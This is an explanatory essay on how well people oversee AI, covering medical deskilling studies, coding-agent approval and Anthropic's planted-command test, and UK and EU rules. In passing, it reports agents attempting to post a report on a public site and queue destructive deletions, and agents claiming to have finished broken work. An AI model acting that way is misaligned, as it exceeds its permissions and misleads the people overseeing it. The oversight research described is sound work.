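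*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists for longer, as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They might have learned that the AI was usually right or stopped checking carefully, and the rejection rates don't show which. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled while patient mortality didn't change. This is encouraging about the workload, but mortality depends on so many other things that only a large change in accuracy would noticeably affect it.

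### Does a person improve a better AI?

The radiologists fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

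The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. Adding the AI improved on people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better, but adding people reduced the AI's performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. Even when the AI was better, people did 0.74 standard deviations better with it than without it.

One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks, two of which had contrasting results. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At classifying birds, people got 81%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Most people are bad at spotting fake reviews, so they can't reliably tell when the AI has misjudged one.

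This is strong evidence about one way of working together, in which a person sees the AI's output and then makes the final decision. More than 95% of the systems worked this way. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and these found a small gain that could easily be chance. The pooled experiments also leave out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, and they mix doctors with students and online workers. The comparison is slightly harsh on the combination of person and AI, because the better of two measured scores is sometimes better by luck, but that can't explain why the result changes sign depending on whether the person or the AI is better.

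The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 cases and didn't tell people whether they had been right. Only ten papers included feedback. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, people working with the AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although that estimate is uncertain. None of the studies randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between them may explain the result. In practice, a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or may never find out.

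Newer models haven't reversed the overall pattern, and the average loss was somewhat larger in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis of generative AI. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on clinical documentation, describes a study in which doctors with access to ChatGPT diagnosed no better than doctors without it, although ChatGPT alone did better than the doctors.

To see what people can add to a model's answers, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave questions on knowledge, long documents and detecting deception to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people recruited online. The model got 68.9% right, and the majority answer among the people who saw each question was right 49.9% of the time. On 8.9% of questions, people were right and the model was wrong, so using the people's answer on exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to about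 78%. Choosing between the two answers based on how confident the model and the people were raised it to 69.3%, because the model was often as confident when wrong as when right.

The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5 points on questions it got wrong, and that smaller gain may be chance. People mostly adopted the model's correct answers and seldom caught its errors. GPT-5-mini is a small model by current standards, and the participants were not experts. Experts might catch more errors, but a stronger model would make fewer.

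### The Polish endoscopists

These experiments compare people with and without AI at one time, so they don't show how months of using it affect a doctor's own skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines this at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in more of their patients prevent more cancer.

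In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. It was switched on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each clinic. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

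There are several others:

- **Workload:** Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking.
- **Different patients:** Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases.
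- **Regression to the mean:** The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. An unusually high rate tends to fall back whatever happens.

The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, also below the 28.4% before AI was introduced. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If AI had a similar effect in Poland, something else was lowering detection even when doctors used it. That could have been a heavier workload, healthier patients, or a loss of skill at searching the bowel that the AI only partly offset.

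Budzyń and colleagues favour the second reading. They point out that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors' unaided results will have declined.

The fall may also matter less for patients than it seems. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per colonoscopy in both periods. They found six cancers before and eight after. Both findings are based on too few cases to rule out harm, but neither is evidence of it.

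### A Norwegian study that found no lasting loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

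| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The experienced doctors probably did not have a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but they may have had a smaller one. The less experienced doctors' final figure is hard to interpret because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

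Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may search less carefully while they are used to having help and recover once it is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also have relied too little on the AI to lose skill by using it. The AI didn't help them find more polyps, perhaps because they paid it little attention.

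The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill through AI only in the Polish study. It calls the result an early signal, which seems right. A temporary drop in attention explains the result at least as well as a lasting loss of skill, and a busier clinic may explain it better than either.

Trainees who learn with AI may never acquire the skill, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". Evidence from colonoscopy is mildly reassuring. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

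### Why lost skill matters if the AI still needs people

A hospital could accept its doctors losing their skills if an AI could do the whole job, but colonoscopy AI can only mark what the camera shows. The doctor still has to steer the camera, look behind the folds of the bowel and find any growths that the AI fails to mark. A less skilled doctor does this worse in every procedure, and nothing alerts them to a growth that they and the AI have both missed.

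Doctors also have to manage when the AI is unavailable. Suppose the Polish doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% entirely because they lost skill, and that AI adds 8.1 points, as it did in the trials. If it adds them to the original 28.4%, doctors find adenomas in 36.5% of patients with AI, and the clinic finds more than it used to as long as the AI is available for at least 43% of colonoscopies. If it adds them to the reduced rate, doctors find adenomas in only 30.5% of patients with AI, and the AI has to be available for at least 74% of colonoscopies. The Polish clinics actually recorded 25.3% with AI, and at that rate they would find adenomas in fewer patients than before even if the AI were always available.

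Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Wharton Human AI Research suggests occasionally taking the AI away to keep people in practice. But the Polish doctors already did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, so if they did lose skill, regular practice wasn't enough to prevent it.

### Failures too rare for these studies to find

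An AI can be more accurate than doctors and still do more harm if a few of its mistakes are much worse than theirs. Suppose a doctor working alone makes 80 minor errors in 1,000 cases. On the same cases, an AI makes 50 minor errors and one severe error that does as much harm as 100 minor ones. The AI's errors then do as much harm as 150 minor errors, compared with 80 for the doctor.

Now suppose the doctor uses the AI and makes 70 minor errors, 20 more than the AI makes alone. An experiment that measured accuracy would find that the doctor makes a better AI less accurate, as the pooled experiments do. But the doctor and the AI together would do less harm than the AI alone if the doctor caught more than one in five of its severe errors. To do less harm than the doctor did alone, the doctor would have to catch more than nine in ten.

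None of these studies measured that share. In the radiology experiment, a failure affecting one patient in 1,000 would probably not have appeared among the 324 patients. The typical participant in the pooled experiments saw about 30 cases. The hospital system's 100,000 scans probably include some rare failures, but radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot. Most of the clots it missed may therefore be in scans that nobody has looked at again.

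People seldom correct an AI's ordinary errors, which suggests they may miss severe ones too, though some severe errors are obvious. A radiologist would probably notice if an AI described a collapsed lung as healthy, even if they couldn't improve on its judgement of faint shadows. But the AI in these experiments was wrong often enough for people to expect mistakes, so they may be more complacent with a more reliable one.

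Rare failures are also the main weakness of dividing cases between doctor and AI. The method Agarwal and colleagues recommend sends a case to the AI alone when the AI's prediction is clear enough. If the AI is confidently and disastrously wrong, no doctor sees the case. Having doctors check a random sample of these cases would prevent only the few failures that happened to be in it.

Researchers could safely measure how many severe AI errors doctors catch by planting false AI predictions among old X-rays whose diagnosis is certain. With one planted error in every 500 images, testing doctors on 200 errors would take 100,000 readings, which would cost about $1 million at the $10 a reading that Agarwal and colleagues paid. Planting errors more often would cost less, but the radiologists would learn to expect them.

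## Software agents that people approve and interrupt

A test with planted errors, like the one proposed for radiologists, already exists for programmers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the AI company Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to supervise a coding agent, and replaced one of the agent's requests to each tester with a clearly dangerous command. The testers approved it 86% of the time. A Tesla driver may miss a fault because there is only a second to act, but the agent waited for the testers' answer, so a lack of time can't explain this result.

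### Where people can step in

A coding agent is a language model with tools for working on a computer. A programmer describes a task, such as adding a refund button to a shop's website. The agent reads the relevant files, plans the work, edits the code, runs commands to test it, and tries again if there are errors. It then returns a diff, a list of the lines it added and removed.

The programmer can reject the plan, refuse permission for an action, interrupt the agent while it works, or review the diff at the end. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Since August 2026, an automated check has made most of these approval decisions by default for new sessions on several paid plans.

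Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the developer asked (51%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command. Much of the intervention that coding agents need therefore consists of explaining what the developer wants, which is unlike taking over the steering of a self-driving car.

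### What people can undo

Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo a bad edit in seconds. If a fault has reached customers, they can often "roll back" the live software to the previous version. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that rollbacks at Google have fallen by a third. Pichai, the chief executive, takes this as a sign of better code. He may be right, but rollbacks would also fall if people took longer to notice faults.

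Rolling back software restores the earlier version but doesn't undo what the faulty version did while it was running. If a faulty refund button pays thousands of customers twice, the shop still has to ask them to return the extra money.

Other actions do damage before there is finished code to review. Anthropic describes two cases that the automated check stopped. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, an agent tried to shut down about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed work in progress on hundreds of processors.

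An agent has to ask before it does something nobody can undo, such as permanently deleting files. Interrupting it seldom helps, because the deletion can finish before anyone has read the command. Asking before ordinary edits mostly wastes time, since the programmer can stop the agent or discard its work later. It would make sense to save permission requests for irreversible actions.

Programmers can also limit what an agent can destroy. A sandbox is a closed environment in which the agent's commands can't reach anything important. Anthropic describes it as high-maintenance because every new capability needs configuring. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 53% restrict their agents' access, but only 20% log or audit what the agents do. Many of the others might struggle to work out which command caused the harm.

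### What a time horizon measures

Coding agents now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same coding and optimisation tasks in tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports these results and finds that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours.

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can safely work alone for 27 hours, because the model is expected to fail half of all tasks that would take a person that long, and it usually finishes or fails much sooner.

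An earlier model shows how quickly the horizon shrinks when the work demands more reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. At 80% success it was 4 hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A curve through those two points has a simple form:

odds of success = 16 hours ÷ length of task

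The model's odds of completing a one-hour task are 16 to 1, a success rate of 94%. It reaches 98%, or odds of 49 to 1, only on tasks of about 20 minutes. If the curve for a 27-hour model has the same shape, that model reaches 98% on tasks of about 33 minutes.

These last figures illustrate the definition and are not measurements. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that some tasks need at least 98% success to be worth automating, but that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. METR's curve also has too few parameters to fit very high success rates separately. An agent that fails at 2% of short tasks would have the same horizon whether its failures were harmless or deleted a database. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that, by METR's own account, very few tasks in its original benchmark punished mistakes.

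### Why people still steer most changes

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes there still needed a person to steer or contribute. The report also found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole.

This is compatible with METR's results. In an earlier note, METR says its tasks tend to be well defined and to require no prior knowledge of a particular codebase. At a company, somebody has to know why the old code looks odd and which customers depend on it. METR also compared models with skilled professionals, but engineers at a leading laboratory would be faster. Models do worse where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains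 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Figures from inside AI companies are much lower than the benchmark's. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some tasks may have been ambiguous or impossible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. Success ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so an average would be a poor guide to how closely someone should check a particular task.

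The 88% figure is weak evidence about safety because it counts a one-sentence correction the same as hours of rewriting, and some people may steer an agent that would have managed without them. The Decoder reports Anthropic's view that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. The break-even condition depends on how much harm people do or fail to prevent when they step in. People very often tell an agent to use a different library, which seldom hurts anyone, but approving one bad deletion can do more harm than a year of such corrections.

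Fewer interventions do not necessarily save labour either. METR expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. If each takes twice as long, the programmer spends as much time intervening as before.

### Approving without looking

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. This rate alone is not a sign that many users click without reading, although Anthropic interprets it that way. If 99% of requests are safe, an attentive user should approve at least 97% of them.

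The planted commands are better evidence, because every tester who approved one made a mistake. Testers caught 13.6% overall. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with automation complacency, though the people who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who read least. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so owners might do better, but even if they caught three times as many, they would miss more than half. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automated check outperforms its customers.

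Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without close review. For the rest it was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way, 70% compared with 43%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people had used agents. This may be because people who approve carelessly run into more problems.

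The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than other respondents did. The survey relies on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample. The result is still a bad sign, since nobody has an obvious reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

People supervise software agents differently as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code, and jc-aiwiki summarises the main figures. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with about 5% for new users.

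This looks like a move from checking each step to watching the work and stopping it when it goes wrong. That is probably an improvement for edits, but it removes the only check that comes early enough to stop an irreversible command. The figures may also reflect people changing an inconvenient default setting, a possibility noted in the study, and they don't show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments.

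Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An automated check that replaces human approval should therefore be compared with the oversight these users provide, as well as with that of the few who read every request.

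### When review is worth its cost

Reviewing finished code takes longer than approving a command, so it is easier to weigh its cost against its benefit. Suppose an agent's changes are right 90% of the time. A reviewer spends half an hour on each, which costs $50, and catches 60% of the faults. Fixing a fault before release costs almost nothing. Review is then worth its cost if:

share of changes with a fault × share of faults caught × cost of an uncaught fault > cost of review

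Here that means 0.1 × 0.6 × cost > $50, so an uncaught fault must cost more than $833. The table shows what happens if the agent improves, first with a reviewer who stays as careful as before and then with one who has become complacent.

| Changes with a fault | Faults caught | Faults released per 1,000 changes | Review is worthwhile if an uncaught fault costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 40 | $833 |
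| 2% | 60% | 8 | $4,167 |
| 2% | 30% | 14 | $8,333 |

Even with the complacent reviewer, the better agent releases far fewer faults than the original did. With no reviewer at all, it would release 20 per 1,000 changes, which is still far fewer. But if the remaining faults are harder to find and more expensive, as METR's remark about complex failures suggests, the count understates the harm. A team might reasonably stop reviewing changes to the wording of a help page but keep reviewing changes to its payment system.

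The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer has time to read everything. Suppose instead that the reviewer has six hours a day, enough for 12 careful reviews, and a faster agent produces 40 changes. Reading all 40 leaves nine minutes for each, and the reviewer catches only 20% of the faults. Suppose also that each released change is worth $500 and each uncaught fault costs $10,000. The reviewer's pay is the same in every row.

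| | Changes released per day | Uncaught faults per day | Value minus harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, careful review | 12 | 0.48 | $1,200 |
| Faster agent, equally reliable, hurried review | 40 | 3.2 | –$12,000 |
| Faster agent with half as many faults per change, hurried review | 40 | 1.6 | $4,000 |

The faster agent makes the team worse off unless it is also more reliable. With hurried review, it beats the original arrangement only if fewer than about 5.9% of its changes contain a fault. The arrangement in the third row is better for the team, but it still releases more than three times as many faults each day as the one in the first. If customers bear those faults and the $500 goes to the company, customers may not see the change as an improvement.

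The team could instead carefully review 12 changes a day and leave the other 28 waiting. This gives the same result as the original agent, plus a backlog that grows by 28 changes a day. Code can usually wait, unlike Waymo's passengers when too many cars need help at once, but a manager who has paid for a faster agent may not want it to wait.

Sorting works better if the team can tell which faults it could undo. Suppose only 12 of the 40 changes could cause a $10,000 fault, and the team can roll back faults in the rest for $500 each. If 10% of changes are faulty, carefully reviewing only those 12 leaves the team $13,800 ahead, compared with $9,280 for a hurried look at all 40. Triage in breast screening follows the same principle, except that here the team sorts changes by the damage a fault could do and doesn't need to estimate how likely each change is to contain one.

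Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that many developers are already short of reviewing time. In it, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-written code, 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible, and 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished work that was incomplete or broken. Most nevertheless said that agents reduced their workload. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose 62% between September and October 2026, which is faster than anyone's reading speed could rise. Some of the extra use will have gone into testing and discarded attempts, so the work awaiting human review may have grown more slowly.

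Reviewers don't necessarily check code more carefully when they're told AI wrote it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

### Leaving approval to software

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the planted commands. It missed 116, and the human testers caught only six of those. Requiring both the check and a person to approve every command would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, while interrupting the person each time a command needed approval.

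That result is strong evidence against asking people about everything, but the number of dangerous commands caught isn't enough to show that the check is good, because software that blocked every command would catch them all and be useless. Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands its check blocks. It reports that people at business customers who use the check submit about 25% more finished changes, which makes constant false alarms unlikely, although teams that were already productive may have adopted it sooner.

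Evidence from real use points the same way but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the sessions. Because all of them had been flagged, these rates don't show how often either arrangement causes harm in general. Users who kept manual approval may also have been doing riskier work.

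When the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Like Bainbridge's operators, the user then takes over after a long period without being asked, when something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Fewer requests should help them concentrate, but the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

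People may do better when they understand what they are approving. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them and only 3% of its individual requests. Some of that difference comes from ordinary disagreements about plans, such as matters of taste. But a plan also describes what will happen to the user's project, while a shell command may be hard to read. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Anthropic could test this by repeating its experiment with the same dangerous commands and adding a plain sentence to each request about what the user would lose.

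## Legal tests in Britain and the European Union

Anthropic could decide for itself when its coding agent should stop asking people for permission, but companies that sell self-driving cars in Britain, or AI for recruitment or welfare decisions in the European Union, will have to satisfy a regulator. A British regulator will mainly judge how well the car drives, while a European one will look more closely at whether people can oversee the system. An AI could easily pass one test and fail the other.

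### The careful and competent driver

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary can authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally on at least some roads. A car travels autonomously only if nobody is controlling it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) therefore can't qualify, however rarely it crashes, because its driver has to watch the road.

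Each authorisation covers particular places and conditions, and makes a company responsible for keeping the car up to standard. The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits a single traffic offence. Waymo's cars in Austin received 20 citations for passing school buses, though they caused no collisions. Under the British rules, the transport secretary could have acted after the first offence, without waiting for crash statistics.

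The transport secretary must also write safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that the roads are safer with the cars than without them. The first standard leaves out drunk, tired or distracted drivers. If Goodall's American figures are a guide, a car that only just met it would crash about a third less often than the average driver.

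The aim of safer roads adds a separate consideration because, like the break-even condition, it concerns the total effect of using the cars. That effect also depends on who buys the cars and how well those buyers handle takeovers.

The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) propose a standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard and that imposing one would delay cars that could prevent injuries. RAND's argument against waiting is similar, but its threshold of 10% safer than average is much less strict. When the previous government consulted on the careful-and-competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

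The draft contains ten principles but no numerical target. Cars should, for example, obey traffic laws, anticipate hazards, interact safely with emergency crews and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The department doesn't expect early British fleets to be large enough to show whether a car has met a numerical target. Kalra's figure of 275 million miles supports this. Britain would need a longer test because its roads have fewer deaths per mile than America's.

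Judging a car's behaviour is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for crash data. An examiner could watch a car drive well for weeks without seeing it encounter a flooded street or closed lane that it can't recognise. The department expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers, but this is an assumption until there are enough crash data to check it.

The draft also leaves out the safety of handing control back to a person, which the department intends to cover in other rules.

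### Who answers for the driving

The person in the driving seat while an authorised car drives itself is its "user-in-charge". The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains that this person must be awake, sober and licensed but doesn't have to watch the road. They may not use a mobile phone, but they may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car needs them.

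The car issues a "transition demand", a request for the person to take over within a set time. Under the Act, the government must make rules to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the person notices the request and has enough time to respond. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, give another alert when time runs out, and handle the situation safely if nobody takes over. Bainbridge wanted much the same for industrial plants.

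The Act doesn't specify how much time the person has to take over. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop if the person hasn't taken over. In December 2025 the department asked whether Britain should set its own minimum and whether users need training. Ten seconds is far longer than the average takeover time in studies, though drivers in the slowest study needed more. At 70 mph a car covers about 310 metres in ten seconds, so it has to detect the problem early or drive safely until the person is ready. Whether the car can stay safe without a response therefore matters more than the exact minimum.

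Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), sets out when the person can be guilty of a driving offence:

| Situation | Is the person liable for how the car is driven? |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | No |
| The car has asked for help, time remains, and the person hasn't taken control | No |
| The person has taken control | Yes, except for an offence that results from the car's earlier driving and not from careless driving by the person |
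| Time has run out, and the person hasn't taken control | Yes, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of response |

Suppose a car approaches a red light too fast and the person takes control a second before the line. If even a careful driver couldn't have stopped, the person isn't liable for crossing it. The company responsible for the car may face a fine or lose its authorisation.

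A person who claims this immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the deadline for taking over hadn't passed. Their defence may therefore depend on records that the company holds. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles* reports that the government may require companies to keep key data for up to 39 months. Tesla's data undermined the driver's account of the Katy crash, but such data could equally clear a driver.

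The immunity removes one of the user's reasons to pay attention, which can be harmful according to the economic models of liability. It does little harm if the car reliably detects when it needs help. But if a car enters closed roadworks without recognising them, as Waymo's did, a user-in-charge who is lawfully looking at the screen probably won't notice them either.

In Britain, a licensed operator will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems when a car has nobody in the driving seat. The regulator could therefore hold the operator to account if a remote helper gave a driverless taxi the wrong answer about a school bus.

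### What Britain has put into force

Most of this is still to come. The transport secretary can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved the safety principles, so nobody in Britain has yet been a user-in-charge. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (October 2026), the industry body techUK expects a further consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year. In *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), Jones Day expects the full Act to come into force from late 2027.

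Companies have been able to apply for permits to run driverless taxis and buses in Britain since May 2026. But when Uber began offering rides in cars driven by software from the British company Wayve, it used an ordinary private-hire licence, which requires a human driver. Popa (2026) reported in September, in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, that the permit route was unused. According to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*, the taxi company Freenow hopes to run fully driverless cars in London as early as 2027, while London's mayor wants to cap their numbers.

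A restriction on advertising will take effect sooner. According to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026), marketing a car as "self-driving" unless the government has authorised it will be an offence from January 7, 2027, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" appears to break this rule. The rule is an easy way to stop buyers from overestimating an AI.

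### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about welfare. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it goes wrong;
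- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or ignore, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or press a "stop" button that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

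The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of Britain's "careful and competent" driver standard. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't require a recruitment program, for example, to outperform the recruiters it assists. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch.

The provision on automation bias is weaker than it may seem, because it only requires overseers to be aware of the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias, so an on-screen warning might satisfy the wording without making anyone check more carefully. A regulator could still demand more, since the system must allow people to oversee it "effectively".

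None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and welfare, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which remain under the EU's vehicle-approval law. Tesla sought European approval for FSD under that law. The AI Act only obliges the European Commission to take its requirements for high-risk AI into account when writing new vehicle rules.

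The AI Act as passed in 2024 adds its requirements to existing medical device law whenever an independent body has to assess the device, which covers most diagnostic software. The maker of a program that reads mammograms must therefore have clinical evidence that the program's benefits outweigh its risks, and must make it possible for people to oversee it. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a radiologist to look at every image. A hospital could argue that radiologists oversee the program effectively by monitoring its scores and reading a sample of the images it clears, but a regulator might disagree.

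### Should a law rely on people who oversee badly?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that such rules can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the rules call for, but the promise of it reassures the public, so governments can keep using flawed systems without fixing them.

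An American case shows how this might happen. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people, even though the company kept the program's method secret. The court relied partly on judges' freedom to disagree with the score, but that freedom is of little use to a judge who can't tell when the score is wrong.

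Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify doing so, produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works, and win approval through a democratic process.

Anthropic's test with planted commands and the pooled experiments on people working with AI support Green's claim that people are bad at oversight. But Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught a machine's errors, so the claim isn't true of every task.

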